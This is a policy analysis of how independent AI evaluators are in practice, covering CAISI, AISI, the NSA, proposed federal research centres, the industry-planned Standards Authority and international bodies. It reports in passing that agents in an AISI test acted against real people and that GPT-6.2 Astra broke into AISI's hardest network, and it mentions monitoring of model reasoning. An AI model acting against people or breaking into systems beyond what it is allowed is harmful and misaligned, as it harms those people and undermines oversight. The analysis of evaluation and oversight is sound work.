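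ABC News describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department. The federal government funds it, so no developer can threaten its budget. But in 2026 the administration had a great deal of control over its leadership, the questions it studied and, apparently, its reports.

In April, the centre's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the head of NIST would fill in and that the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

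The administration also picks some of the centre's questions. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI the reasonable task of studying whether Chinese models censor answers or follow Communist Party talking points. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek that September covered political content.

In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited press reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. By August, Congress was asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

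They had not stopped completely. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 after the first press reports of the order, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Both models are Chinese. If the administration allows reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models but holds back those on American ones, the public would get a misleading picture even if everything CAISI publishes is accurate.

According to ABC News, two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could change or tone down findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, since the centre could gain influence while losing independence.

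### Neutrality, expertise and secrecy

Independence is different from neutrality. A campaign group that wants to ban frontier AI may be independent of every company and government and still interpret every ambiguous result as a danger. A civil servant may be neutral about the result but lack independence because they need a minister's approval to publish it.

Independence can also conflict with expertise. Someone who has worked at Anthropic knows how a frontier developer operates, but may still have friends there or own shares in the company. One remedy is to exclude that person from tests of Anthropic's models. If the Post's account is right, the White House instead removed Burns. This may have reduced Anthropic's influence on the centre, but it also deprived the centre of expertise and showed how easily the White House could remove its director.

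Secrecy is also separate from independence. A classified finding can be independent if nobody pressured the people who reached it, and officials can heavily edit a report before publishing it. But outsiders have little chance of detecting such pressure without seeing the evidence.

### How three testers compare

| | Non-profit such as METR | AISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Often from charities | From the science ministry, DSIT | From the federal government |
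| Access to unreleased models | Developer's permission | Developer's permission | Developer's permission |
| Choice of head | Its own board | The government | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Questions | Its own, within the access agreed | Its own, within a remit set by ministers | Set with other agencies under an executive order |
| Control of reports | Depends on the contract | Within a government department | Classified, and the director decides what to share |
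| Staff | From a small field that includes developers | Include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Largely secret |

A non-profit can be free of government control and still depend heavily on developers. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to confidential information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when the resulting assessments take place, what they cover and whether they are published.

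A developer that controls which test reports are published can mislead the public even if every tester is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that each tester has a 30% chance of missing. A developer that hires one tester has a 30% chance of getting a clean report. If it hires three and can choose which report to publish, it has about a 66% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.7³), assuming the testers' misses are independent.

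METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment shows that a non-profit can provide useful reassurance while relying on a company's cooperation. But to judge how much weight the review deserves, readers would also need to know whether Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing a harsher one.

### An institute inside a ministry

AISI is a directorate of DSIT, which also promotes the AI industry. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* covers both economic opportunities and security, and promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. A minister who wants to protect such a deal has a reason to want AISI to avoid embarrassing the company.

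The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2024 that an earlier British body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was supposed to become independent but never did, which made it less effective. The institute wanted AISI to have operational freedom, with limited political control over it. Two years later, AISI was still part of the ministry.

AISI has published some unwelcome findings, including its account of how agents in its own test acted against real people. This account embarrassed AISI and two American developers but did not directly contradict government policy. A report that voluntary access had failed, issued while ministers were still defending it, would be a stronger test of AISI's independence.

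### Research with a company under test

AISI's research partnership with Google DeepMind creates a different problem. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and ideas, joint publications, and work on monitoring a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind (2025) also promised access to its proprietary models.

This could give AISI a much better understanding of the models than it would get from a few weeks of testing. But if its staff help Google DeepMind design a way to monitor a model's reasoning, and later have to judge whether a new model is safe enough with that monitoring, they would be assessing their own work. They might overlook the same weaknesses they missed when designing it.

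Joint publications also need to be distinguished from AISI's independent findings. Co-authors normally must agree on what they publish, so a joint paper gives Google DeepMind more influence over the wording than it should have over a test of its own models. AISI should disclose the partnership whenever it reports on a Google model, although the partnership does not show that AISI treats the company leniently.

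### The NSA's two roles

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the secret threshold for hacking ability, and its director decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu's October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that combining these roles weakens the system's credibility because no outside expert can correct mistakes.

If the NSA wrongly decides that a model meets the threshold, the developer may face delays and the government wastes resources. A dangerous model that the NSA wrongly places below the threshold may launch without the necessary safeguards. According to the memo, developers also have less reason to take part because they cannot see the tests or check whether the NSA treats companies consistently.

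The other agencies that help develop the benchmark and the officials the NSA director has to consult may catch some mistakes. But none of them is independent of the administration, and the director has the final say.

Most of the system is voluntary, but companies cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and the agency may not tell them the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). A developer could therefore find it hard to challenge a mistake. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* asks more broadly who gets to learn the evaluations' results, and warns that the secrecy undermines public trust in the United States and abroad.

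The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. A top official says the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026). Because the NSA hacks foreign targets, a model that is good at finding software flaws could be valuable to it as well as dangerous. Separating the testers from the staff who do the hacking would reduce this conflict of interest, but outsiders could not easily check the separation.

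### The proposed outside assessors

Liu's memo proposes that federally funded research and development centres test the models. Universities, non-profits and companies run these centres for the government. The memo names four that already do classified work, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

Government agencies would still write the benchmark. A developer that volunteered a model would give the centre access to it, and the centre's staff would test it in an isolated environment and keep full logs. For each standard, they would state in a classified report whether the model exceeded the threshold, did not exceed it, or gave an unclear result. The NSA director would then make the decision. The government already uses a similar system for cloud services, in which outside assessors check security and federal officials decide whether to accept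 the risk.

In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. It expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, which would put the running costs at about $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation. The work would need 38 to 58 staff years, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Defense Department to use at such centres each year. The memo describes its staffing figure as very general and hypothetical, and recommends that the department formally estimate the cost.

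Even the lowest running cost is twice CAISI's budget, so the government could expand CAISI instead. According to the memo, CAISI may have too few staff to test enough models within 30 days, and the executive order keeps authority with the security agencies. But more money could solve the staffing problem, and the NSA could still make the final decision even if CAISI ran the tests. The research centres' clearer advantage is that they already have secure facilities and staff with clearances.

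The centres would be largely independent of developers, because the Defense Department would pay them and their contracts would restrict outside work. They would be much less independent of government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) explains that federal rules require such centres to be objective and free from conflicts of interest, but also to disclose their activities fully to their sponsoring agency. The Defense Department must approve all work by its centres before placing it on contract, and each contract comes up for renewal at least every five years.

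The centres would depend on the Defense Department while checking one of its agencies, the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* describes a centre's long partnership with its sponsor as a way to align it with government priorities, and its independent status as allowing objective analysis. These aims are often compatible, but outside assessors matter most when the two conflict.

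In the memo, Liu admits that the centres are "not perfectly insulated", but they would still be an improvement. An NSA director who rejected their findings would leave a record that an inspector or a congressional committee with the right clearances might later examine. A centre sponsored by another department would be a stronger check. The Energy Department, which sponsored 16 such centres in 2021, could sponsor one, but its staff would also need access to the secret benchmark.

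### Does independence reduce access?

The argument that more independence means less access depends on the assumptions that developers control access, that they give less of it to testers who might embarrass them, and that independent testers are more likely to embarrass them.

Developers control access to unreleased closed models in Britain and the United States. They do not control access to open models, and their control over closed ones is incomplete in the EU. A tester with a legal right to the evidence has less need to accommodate developers, although a company can still be slow or unhelpful.

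The evidence on whether developers punish critical testers is mixed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations grew into access at various stages of model development, which suggests that a good relationship helps testers gain access. But AISI was finding flaws in Anthropic's safeguards during this period, so private criticism did not end the relationship.

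Developers may withhold access from evaluators that criticise them publicly. Anthropic left AISI out of the Mythos 5.1 release a few weeks after AISI published its account of what Mythos 5 had done. This would fit that pattern, but the White House's policy explains it at least as well. OpenAI is a counterexample, since AISI published an unflattering result for GPT-6 Astra in September and by December had still tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards off.

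Some kinds of independence are more likely than others to lead to embarrassment for a developer. An evaluator's right to publish without the developer's consent clearly increases that risk, and does so much more than a secure budget or a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss.

Independence from government could improve access, because a company may share more with a technical body if ministers cannot direct its work or use its findings for political purposes. This is partly why the Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to leave its ministry. The main conflict is therefore between access and the right to publish, and clear terms can reduce it.

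### Safeguards for independence

The tester and the developer should agree on the terms of publication before testing starts. The developer could have two weeks, for example, to correct factual errors and identify details that would help attackers. The tester would then decide what to publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a chance to correct mistakes without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. Testers should also announce that a test has begun, so that a company cannot commission several reports and hide some of them.

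For classified work, the public could learn which bodies ran a test and whether they disagreed, while a committee with security clearances read the full report. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent evaluation and "transparent and tiered disclosure" in the related field of estimating AI risks. Tiered disclosure would not let the public check the NSA's results, but it would make it harder for the agency to suppress an inconvenient one unnoticed.

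A multi-year budget protects a tester from sudden cuts after an unwelcome report. AISI has a four-year budget, but DSIT could still revise it. A budget set in law or approved separately by Parliament would be more secure. The Tony Blair Institute also wanted AISI to be more open about its funding and how it allocates resources, which would help outsiders notice if a sensitive area of work suddenly lost money.

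Private auditors have an incentive to be lenient if the companies they examine choose and pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund the system through industry fees. Developers could then no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. But the fees would be voluntary, so developers that disliked the system could refuse to join.

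A fixed term helps protect the head of an institute if the government can end it early only for a stated reason, such as misconduct. This protection may be difficult to secure in the United States. The clearinghouse proposal argues that federal agencies have become less independent because of recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss officials. As a federal body, the clearinghouse might also be vulnerable to this political pressure.

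Conflict-of-interest rules should apply both when staff join a testing body and when they leave. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. But a long ban would make hiring harder in such a small field, and it might have kept some of AISI's senior staff from joining. A more practical rule would require new staff to sell any shares in developers and keep them off tests of their former employer's models for a year or two. Similar limits should apply when they leave, since someone who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient when testing its models.

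Institutes should also separate advice from audit. AISI could have one team help Google DeepMind improve its monitoring and another test whether the monitoring works. But both teams would answer to the same director, so a body that did not help design the most important safeguards should test them. After the outside testers have made their own first attempt, AISI's advisers could tell them where the safeguards are likely to be weak.

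## Capture by the industry or the state

An evaluator is captured when the developers it examines or the ministers it answers to consistently steer its work towards their own interests and away from the public's. It can depend on either group and still serve the public well.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler described the classic form of capture, in which established companies welcome strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep out competitors. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which is broad enough to include honest advice. Later research, including work in a volume edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, also deals with companies that want weak rules or none.

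*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on Carpenter and Dal Bó to define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad rule that officials write without industry influence is therefore not capture, and neither is a good rule that a company lobbied for. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, because companies know things that officials don't.

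Suppose OpenAI tells AISI that an AISI biology test exaggerates the danger, and AISI drops the test. If the test was faulty, AISI has benefited from OpenAI's expertise. If AISI's staff had already reached the same view, the two simply agree. But if the test was sound and AISI dropped it to secure access to OpenAI's next model, that is a step towards capture. Outsiders could not distinguish these cases without knowing what AISI's staff thought before the complaint, whether an independent specialist agrees that the test was faulty, and whether AISI treats complaints from less powerful companies the same way. They would also need to see more than one such incident.

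The public interest is also hard to define. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to providing legal certainty. The problem is smaller for a body that only tests models, since almost everyone wants its results to be accurate and to reach the people who need them.

### What the interviews found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities and civil society, and a few with Europeans. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

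| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting a company's own safety policy as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that need expensive computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting engineers who build AI as the only real experts |
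| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, the danger Stigler had described. The sample was small and not random, and the number of experts who mentioned a channel of influence does not measure how much that channel changed policy.

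None of the experts thought companies were trying at the time to capture regulatory institutions by influencing their design. That finding is now outdated, since three leading developers were planning their own standards body by September 2026.

A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), looks for capture in news coverage and describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. It analyses articles published around large international AI events and identifies 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which likens the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles can document an attempt to influence a decision, but they rarely show what officials would have decided without it. Both studies are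 therefore better evidence that companies try to shape policy than that they have captured it.

### How dependence could turn into capture

Voluntary access is the most obvious route to capture for an institute like AISI. Its staff want to test the next model, and they know the developer can refuse without giving a reason. A manager might therefore soften a sentence or choose a less awkward question before anyone at the company complains. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that companies grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, so the pressure returns with every model. But AISI has published unflattering results about OpenAI's models and kept its access to them, so this is still only a plausible risk.

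Developers also know more than officials about how their models work. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. An institute that runs its own tests is better protected than a legislator, but if it uses a developer's tests, it also adopts the developer's idea of what is dangerous.

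People who move between government and industry can carry influence in both directions. Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising technology companies, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024, but one expected the officials who wrote the first AI rules to be in great demand. Even without bribery, testers who trained with a developer's staff and meet them at the same conferences may come to share their view of which risks are serious. Many of the experts thought there was little anyone could do about that.

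Capture can begin before any testing, when the agenda is set. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal oversight of frontier AI in June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. By July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing before release and an American-led body to set standards. This may be honest agreement, since many of the industry's critics want outside testing too. It would be a clearer sign of capture if officials ignored subjects that the companies had left out of their proposals. A Council on Foreign Relations publication warns that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and neglected jobs, privacy and inequality.

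Governments fund AISI and CAISI, so industry money is more likely to influence them through the research they rely on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a 2024 paper calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research. This shows a conflict of interest, but not that it changed the paper's recommendations. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 14 specialists about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. It concluded that lasting funding from outside the industry would support independent monitoring more than any other structural change.

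### Capture by governments

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls the threat from the regulator itself the inverse of capture. One example it gives is the American government's conversion of its safety institute into CAISI, which it takes as a sign that a government's goals may not match those of safety. But it makes little difference to the public whether a company or a minister suppresses a finding. The same two-part test works for both, with political influence replacing industry influence when the threat comes from the government.

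However, an elected government is entitled to set the priorities of a body it pays for. When British ministers announced that AISI would study security risks and not bias, anyone who disagreed could say so and vote accordingly. If a minister quietly held back evidence that a favoured company's model was dangerous, voters would not know to object. Political direction looks much more like capture when it is secret or when it affects the body's findings as well as its choice of topics.

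By this standard, the removal of "safety" from the institutes' names is weak evidence of capture. The official reasons ranged from the science of measurement to an American complaint about censorship. Some were openly political, but governments gave them in public. The work also changed less than the names. AISI stopped covering one subject but went on to build harder tests of hacking, and the Network published more detailed advice after its name changed than before.

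The reported order that CAISI stop publishing its findings on frontier models is more troubling, because the American government and American developers would both benefit if only reports on Chinese models appeared. The reason may instead be security, since the strongest models are American and details of what they can do might be more useful to attackers. But AISI published a summary of how GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest network, which suggests that CAISI could publish something too.

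The turmoil over CAISI's leadership is harder to interpret. The White House's removal of Burns suggests political control. When Burns's successor resigned, however, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the centre was believed to have lost influence in a struggle between departments over who should lead on AI. That could happen without anyone wanting to change the centre's findings. Among the institutes, CAISI is the strongest candidate for political capture, but the public record doesn't show who ordered what, or why.

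### The planned Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA, which regulates them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, argues that testing has to keep up with the technology, which takes a great deal of money for the best people and computing power. Most of that money would probably come from industry. The body he proposes would decide which models counted as frontier models and update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to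 pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would first design tests in consultation with developers and later create secret ones of its own, so that developers could not train their models to pass.

The proposal also suited the politics of the time, because the administration opposed licensing and an industry-funded body would not need taxpayers' money. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the administration who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering such a body under SEC oversight.

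Other companies objected to the idea. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, reportedly advised President Trump against it, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, says a draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

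OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. There had been no news of a launch by early December.

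If these accounts are right, two companies helped to remove public oversight from a body that three others had wanted the government to supervise. This would show companies influencing an outcome, which most of the evidence on AI capture cannot do. Their influence may not be the whole explanation, because *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports only that the draft order failed to win enough support within the administration. Whether the public lost anything also depends on how well the supervised body would have worked.

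On 30 September, the White House announced a different arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to stronger internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has no means of enforcement and that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". Zuckerberg called the commitment a start. It leaves room for the Standards Authority, since someone will have to define a proper audit.

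### Who would write the rules

The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices and decide who is qualified to audit them. Its planners had not settled whether it would also test models itself. 李 reports that some doubted CAISI had the resources to do all the testing frontier models need, but the planners had not agreed how to divide the work.

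The simplest fear is that the founders would write standards that their own models could easily pass. The opposite fear is Stigler's, that they would write standards too burdensome for smaller rivals and open-source developers to meet. One set of rules could do both. Suppose the Authority required every frontier developer to employ 50 compliance staff and complete a long report, but set lax limits on what a model could help a criminal do. Google could easily employ the extra staff, but a small competitor might give up, and the public would be little safer.

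Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to join the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. They would then have to follow rules they may not have helped write. Their complaints would also deserve some caution, since Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when it suits them.

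The power to qualify auditors can also lead to capture, though less obviously. An auditor who gave Anthropic a harsh report would need the continuing approval of a body that Anthropic had helped to found, and this could influence the auditor even if nobody made a threat.

The field is small, as the names under discussion in September show. Candidates to lead the Authority included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Sriram Krishnan. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan, who moved from the investment firm a16z to the White House in January 2025 and left the White House in June 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The planners had not yet contacted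 everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano are among the people who know most about testing frontier models, but METR might need the Authority's approval as an auditor, and Christiano would help set standards for OpenAI.

### The comparison with FINRA

The planned Authority resembles FINRA less than the original proposal did:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
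|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
| Powers | Can fine firms and label risky ones | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | Not announced |

The lack of a supervisor also limits the Authority's powers. Kahn explains that the SEC is the only federal agency explicitly authorized by law to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. Without a new law or powers delegated by the SEC, the Authority could probably do little to a company that left.

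Even with a supervisor, FINRA has a mixed record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. For example, if a company saves $20 million by skipping a safety measure and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, any fine below $80 million (20 ÷ 0.25) leaves it better off on average. A frontier developer could gain far more than $20 million by launching a month before its rivals.

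FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but did not use it on any firm in the first year. The consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises law firms that bring securities cases, but the gap is still hard to dismiss. These criticisms show that a regulator can appear lenient even with a public majority on its board and a federal agency above it, though they don't prove that brokerages have captured FINRA.

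A Council on Foreign Relations paper co-written by two former AI advisers at the NSA and NIST argued in July, when federal oversight still seemed likely, that a body modelled on FINRA could work if several design problems were solved. The body would need guaranteed access to models, and protection against spies because it would hold secrets from every leading developer. Allies would be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. A public majority on the board might not be enough either, since public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, a problem known as "composition drift".

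Their first design condition is to separate three functions, in both structure and funding, from the start. One group, which would take no money from AI companies, would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an existing engineering body such as MLCommons. Evaluation would be separate from both. This separation is meant to avoid the problem with credit ratings, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

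The Standards Authority would probably fail this condition, because the companies that founded it would also be defining safety, and it might also run the tests. But if the companies can't pay for the definitions, the money has to come from a government or charities, and a government could steer the definitions for political reasons. Several funders with different interests would be safer than one.

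### Remedies from other industries

The evidence from finance is clearer about what to avoid than about what works. Letting a company choose and pay its own examiner has a bad record there. FINRA has public oversight and a public majority on its board, but these haven't stopped accusations of leniency, so the Authority should treat them as a minimum.

Disclosure rules are inexpensive, but most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. One expert, however, cited two American laws, on lobbying and on agents of foreign governments, as strictly enforced rules that work. Limits on moving between government and industry are common elsewhere but harder to apply in AI, partly because ethics offices often don't know the industry well enough to recognise a conflict of interest.

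Wei and colleagues put more weight on giving governments and civil society their own technical experts, who can challenge what a company tells them. They also want people outside the industry to have more say in policy. One interviewee thought the stage before a law is drafted might be the most important, since the first draft tends to determine how everyone sees the problem. The Standards Authority was still at that stage in autumn 2026, and the people reported to be planning it worked for the companies it would judge or were in talks with those companies.

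Yoshua Bengio has asked for two further safeguards: a clear timetable for making the voluntary system compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. A timetable would need a law or a government order. Companies could arrange the audits themselves and let someone else decide which auditors are qualified.

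## A network of institutes or a new international institution

Three American companies are planning the Standards Authority, but people in almost every country use their models. Several governments now want an international institution to do part of the job. Whether they need one depends on the function, because national institutes can handle some functions by sharing what they find. For example, ten institutes can each run a hacking test and exchange the results. They would find it harder to check whether a government supervises its own developers properly, because that government may refuse them access.

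### The Finnish and Norwegian call

In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks for three things:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
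- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

National institutes and governments could carry out the first two demands without a new body. The third demand is cautiously worded. It names no thresholds, and "enable verification" could mean anything from sending inspectors to helping others check for themselves. The word "mandatory" looks odd in a list of requests to companies.

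The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Leaders of more than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). The first list included five of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, represented by the president of the European Commission. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States were not on it.

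Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson's *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (2026). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot overrule them. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and said the leading AI countries must share information about new dangers, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

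Seven weeks after the call, at a meeting in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Unlike a voluntary pledge, an institution with a right to inspect needs a treaty.

### What OpenAI and Britain want

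OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the nuclear inspection agency for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy the most powerful models. In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council on the company's safety work and the importance of international cooperation (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was to speak at the same session. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had asked companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access.

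These executives may well be sincere, but a worldwide rule also suits a company that fears falling behind its competitors if it slows down alone. An institution that takes ten years to negotiate would place no burden on developers during that time.

Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its G20 presidency to push for agreement and wanted to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham had also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The announcement mentions no new international institution, so the "Manchester Compact" looks closer to a network with shared principles than to a central agency.

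Burnham went a little further, telling senior MPs that the independent experts who check developers could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Embedding them could give them much better access than a few weeks of testing, but it would not determine what they could publish. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning Burnham, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

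The British government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would spare companies from following 20 different sets of rules. But if the talks fail, Britain will have gone a year with neither an agreement nor a law.

### The United States and China

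Donald Trump rejected international oversight of AI the day after Finland and Norway published their call. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said that regulation would stifle growth and that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. Earlier that month, he had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" while boasting of the government's regulatory power over AI companies. The administration therefore objects to foreign control of AI but has been quite willing to exercise its own.

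China did not sign the call either, but it has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it there on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil and Ethiopia, and describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system.

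China's president, Xi Jinping, said that the UN should have an important role in governing AI and that no country should put its own security above that of others. His promises alongside WAICO's launch were mostly about development, including 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries (*Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, 2026). WAICO's stated aims include making AI safe, but the published accounts of the agreement do not mention testing models or inspecting developers.

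Kazakhstan's president signed the Finnish and Norwegian call two months after the country joined WAICO, so governments do not yet have to choose between the two. They might have to if WAICO starts writing technical standards.

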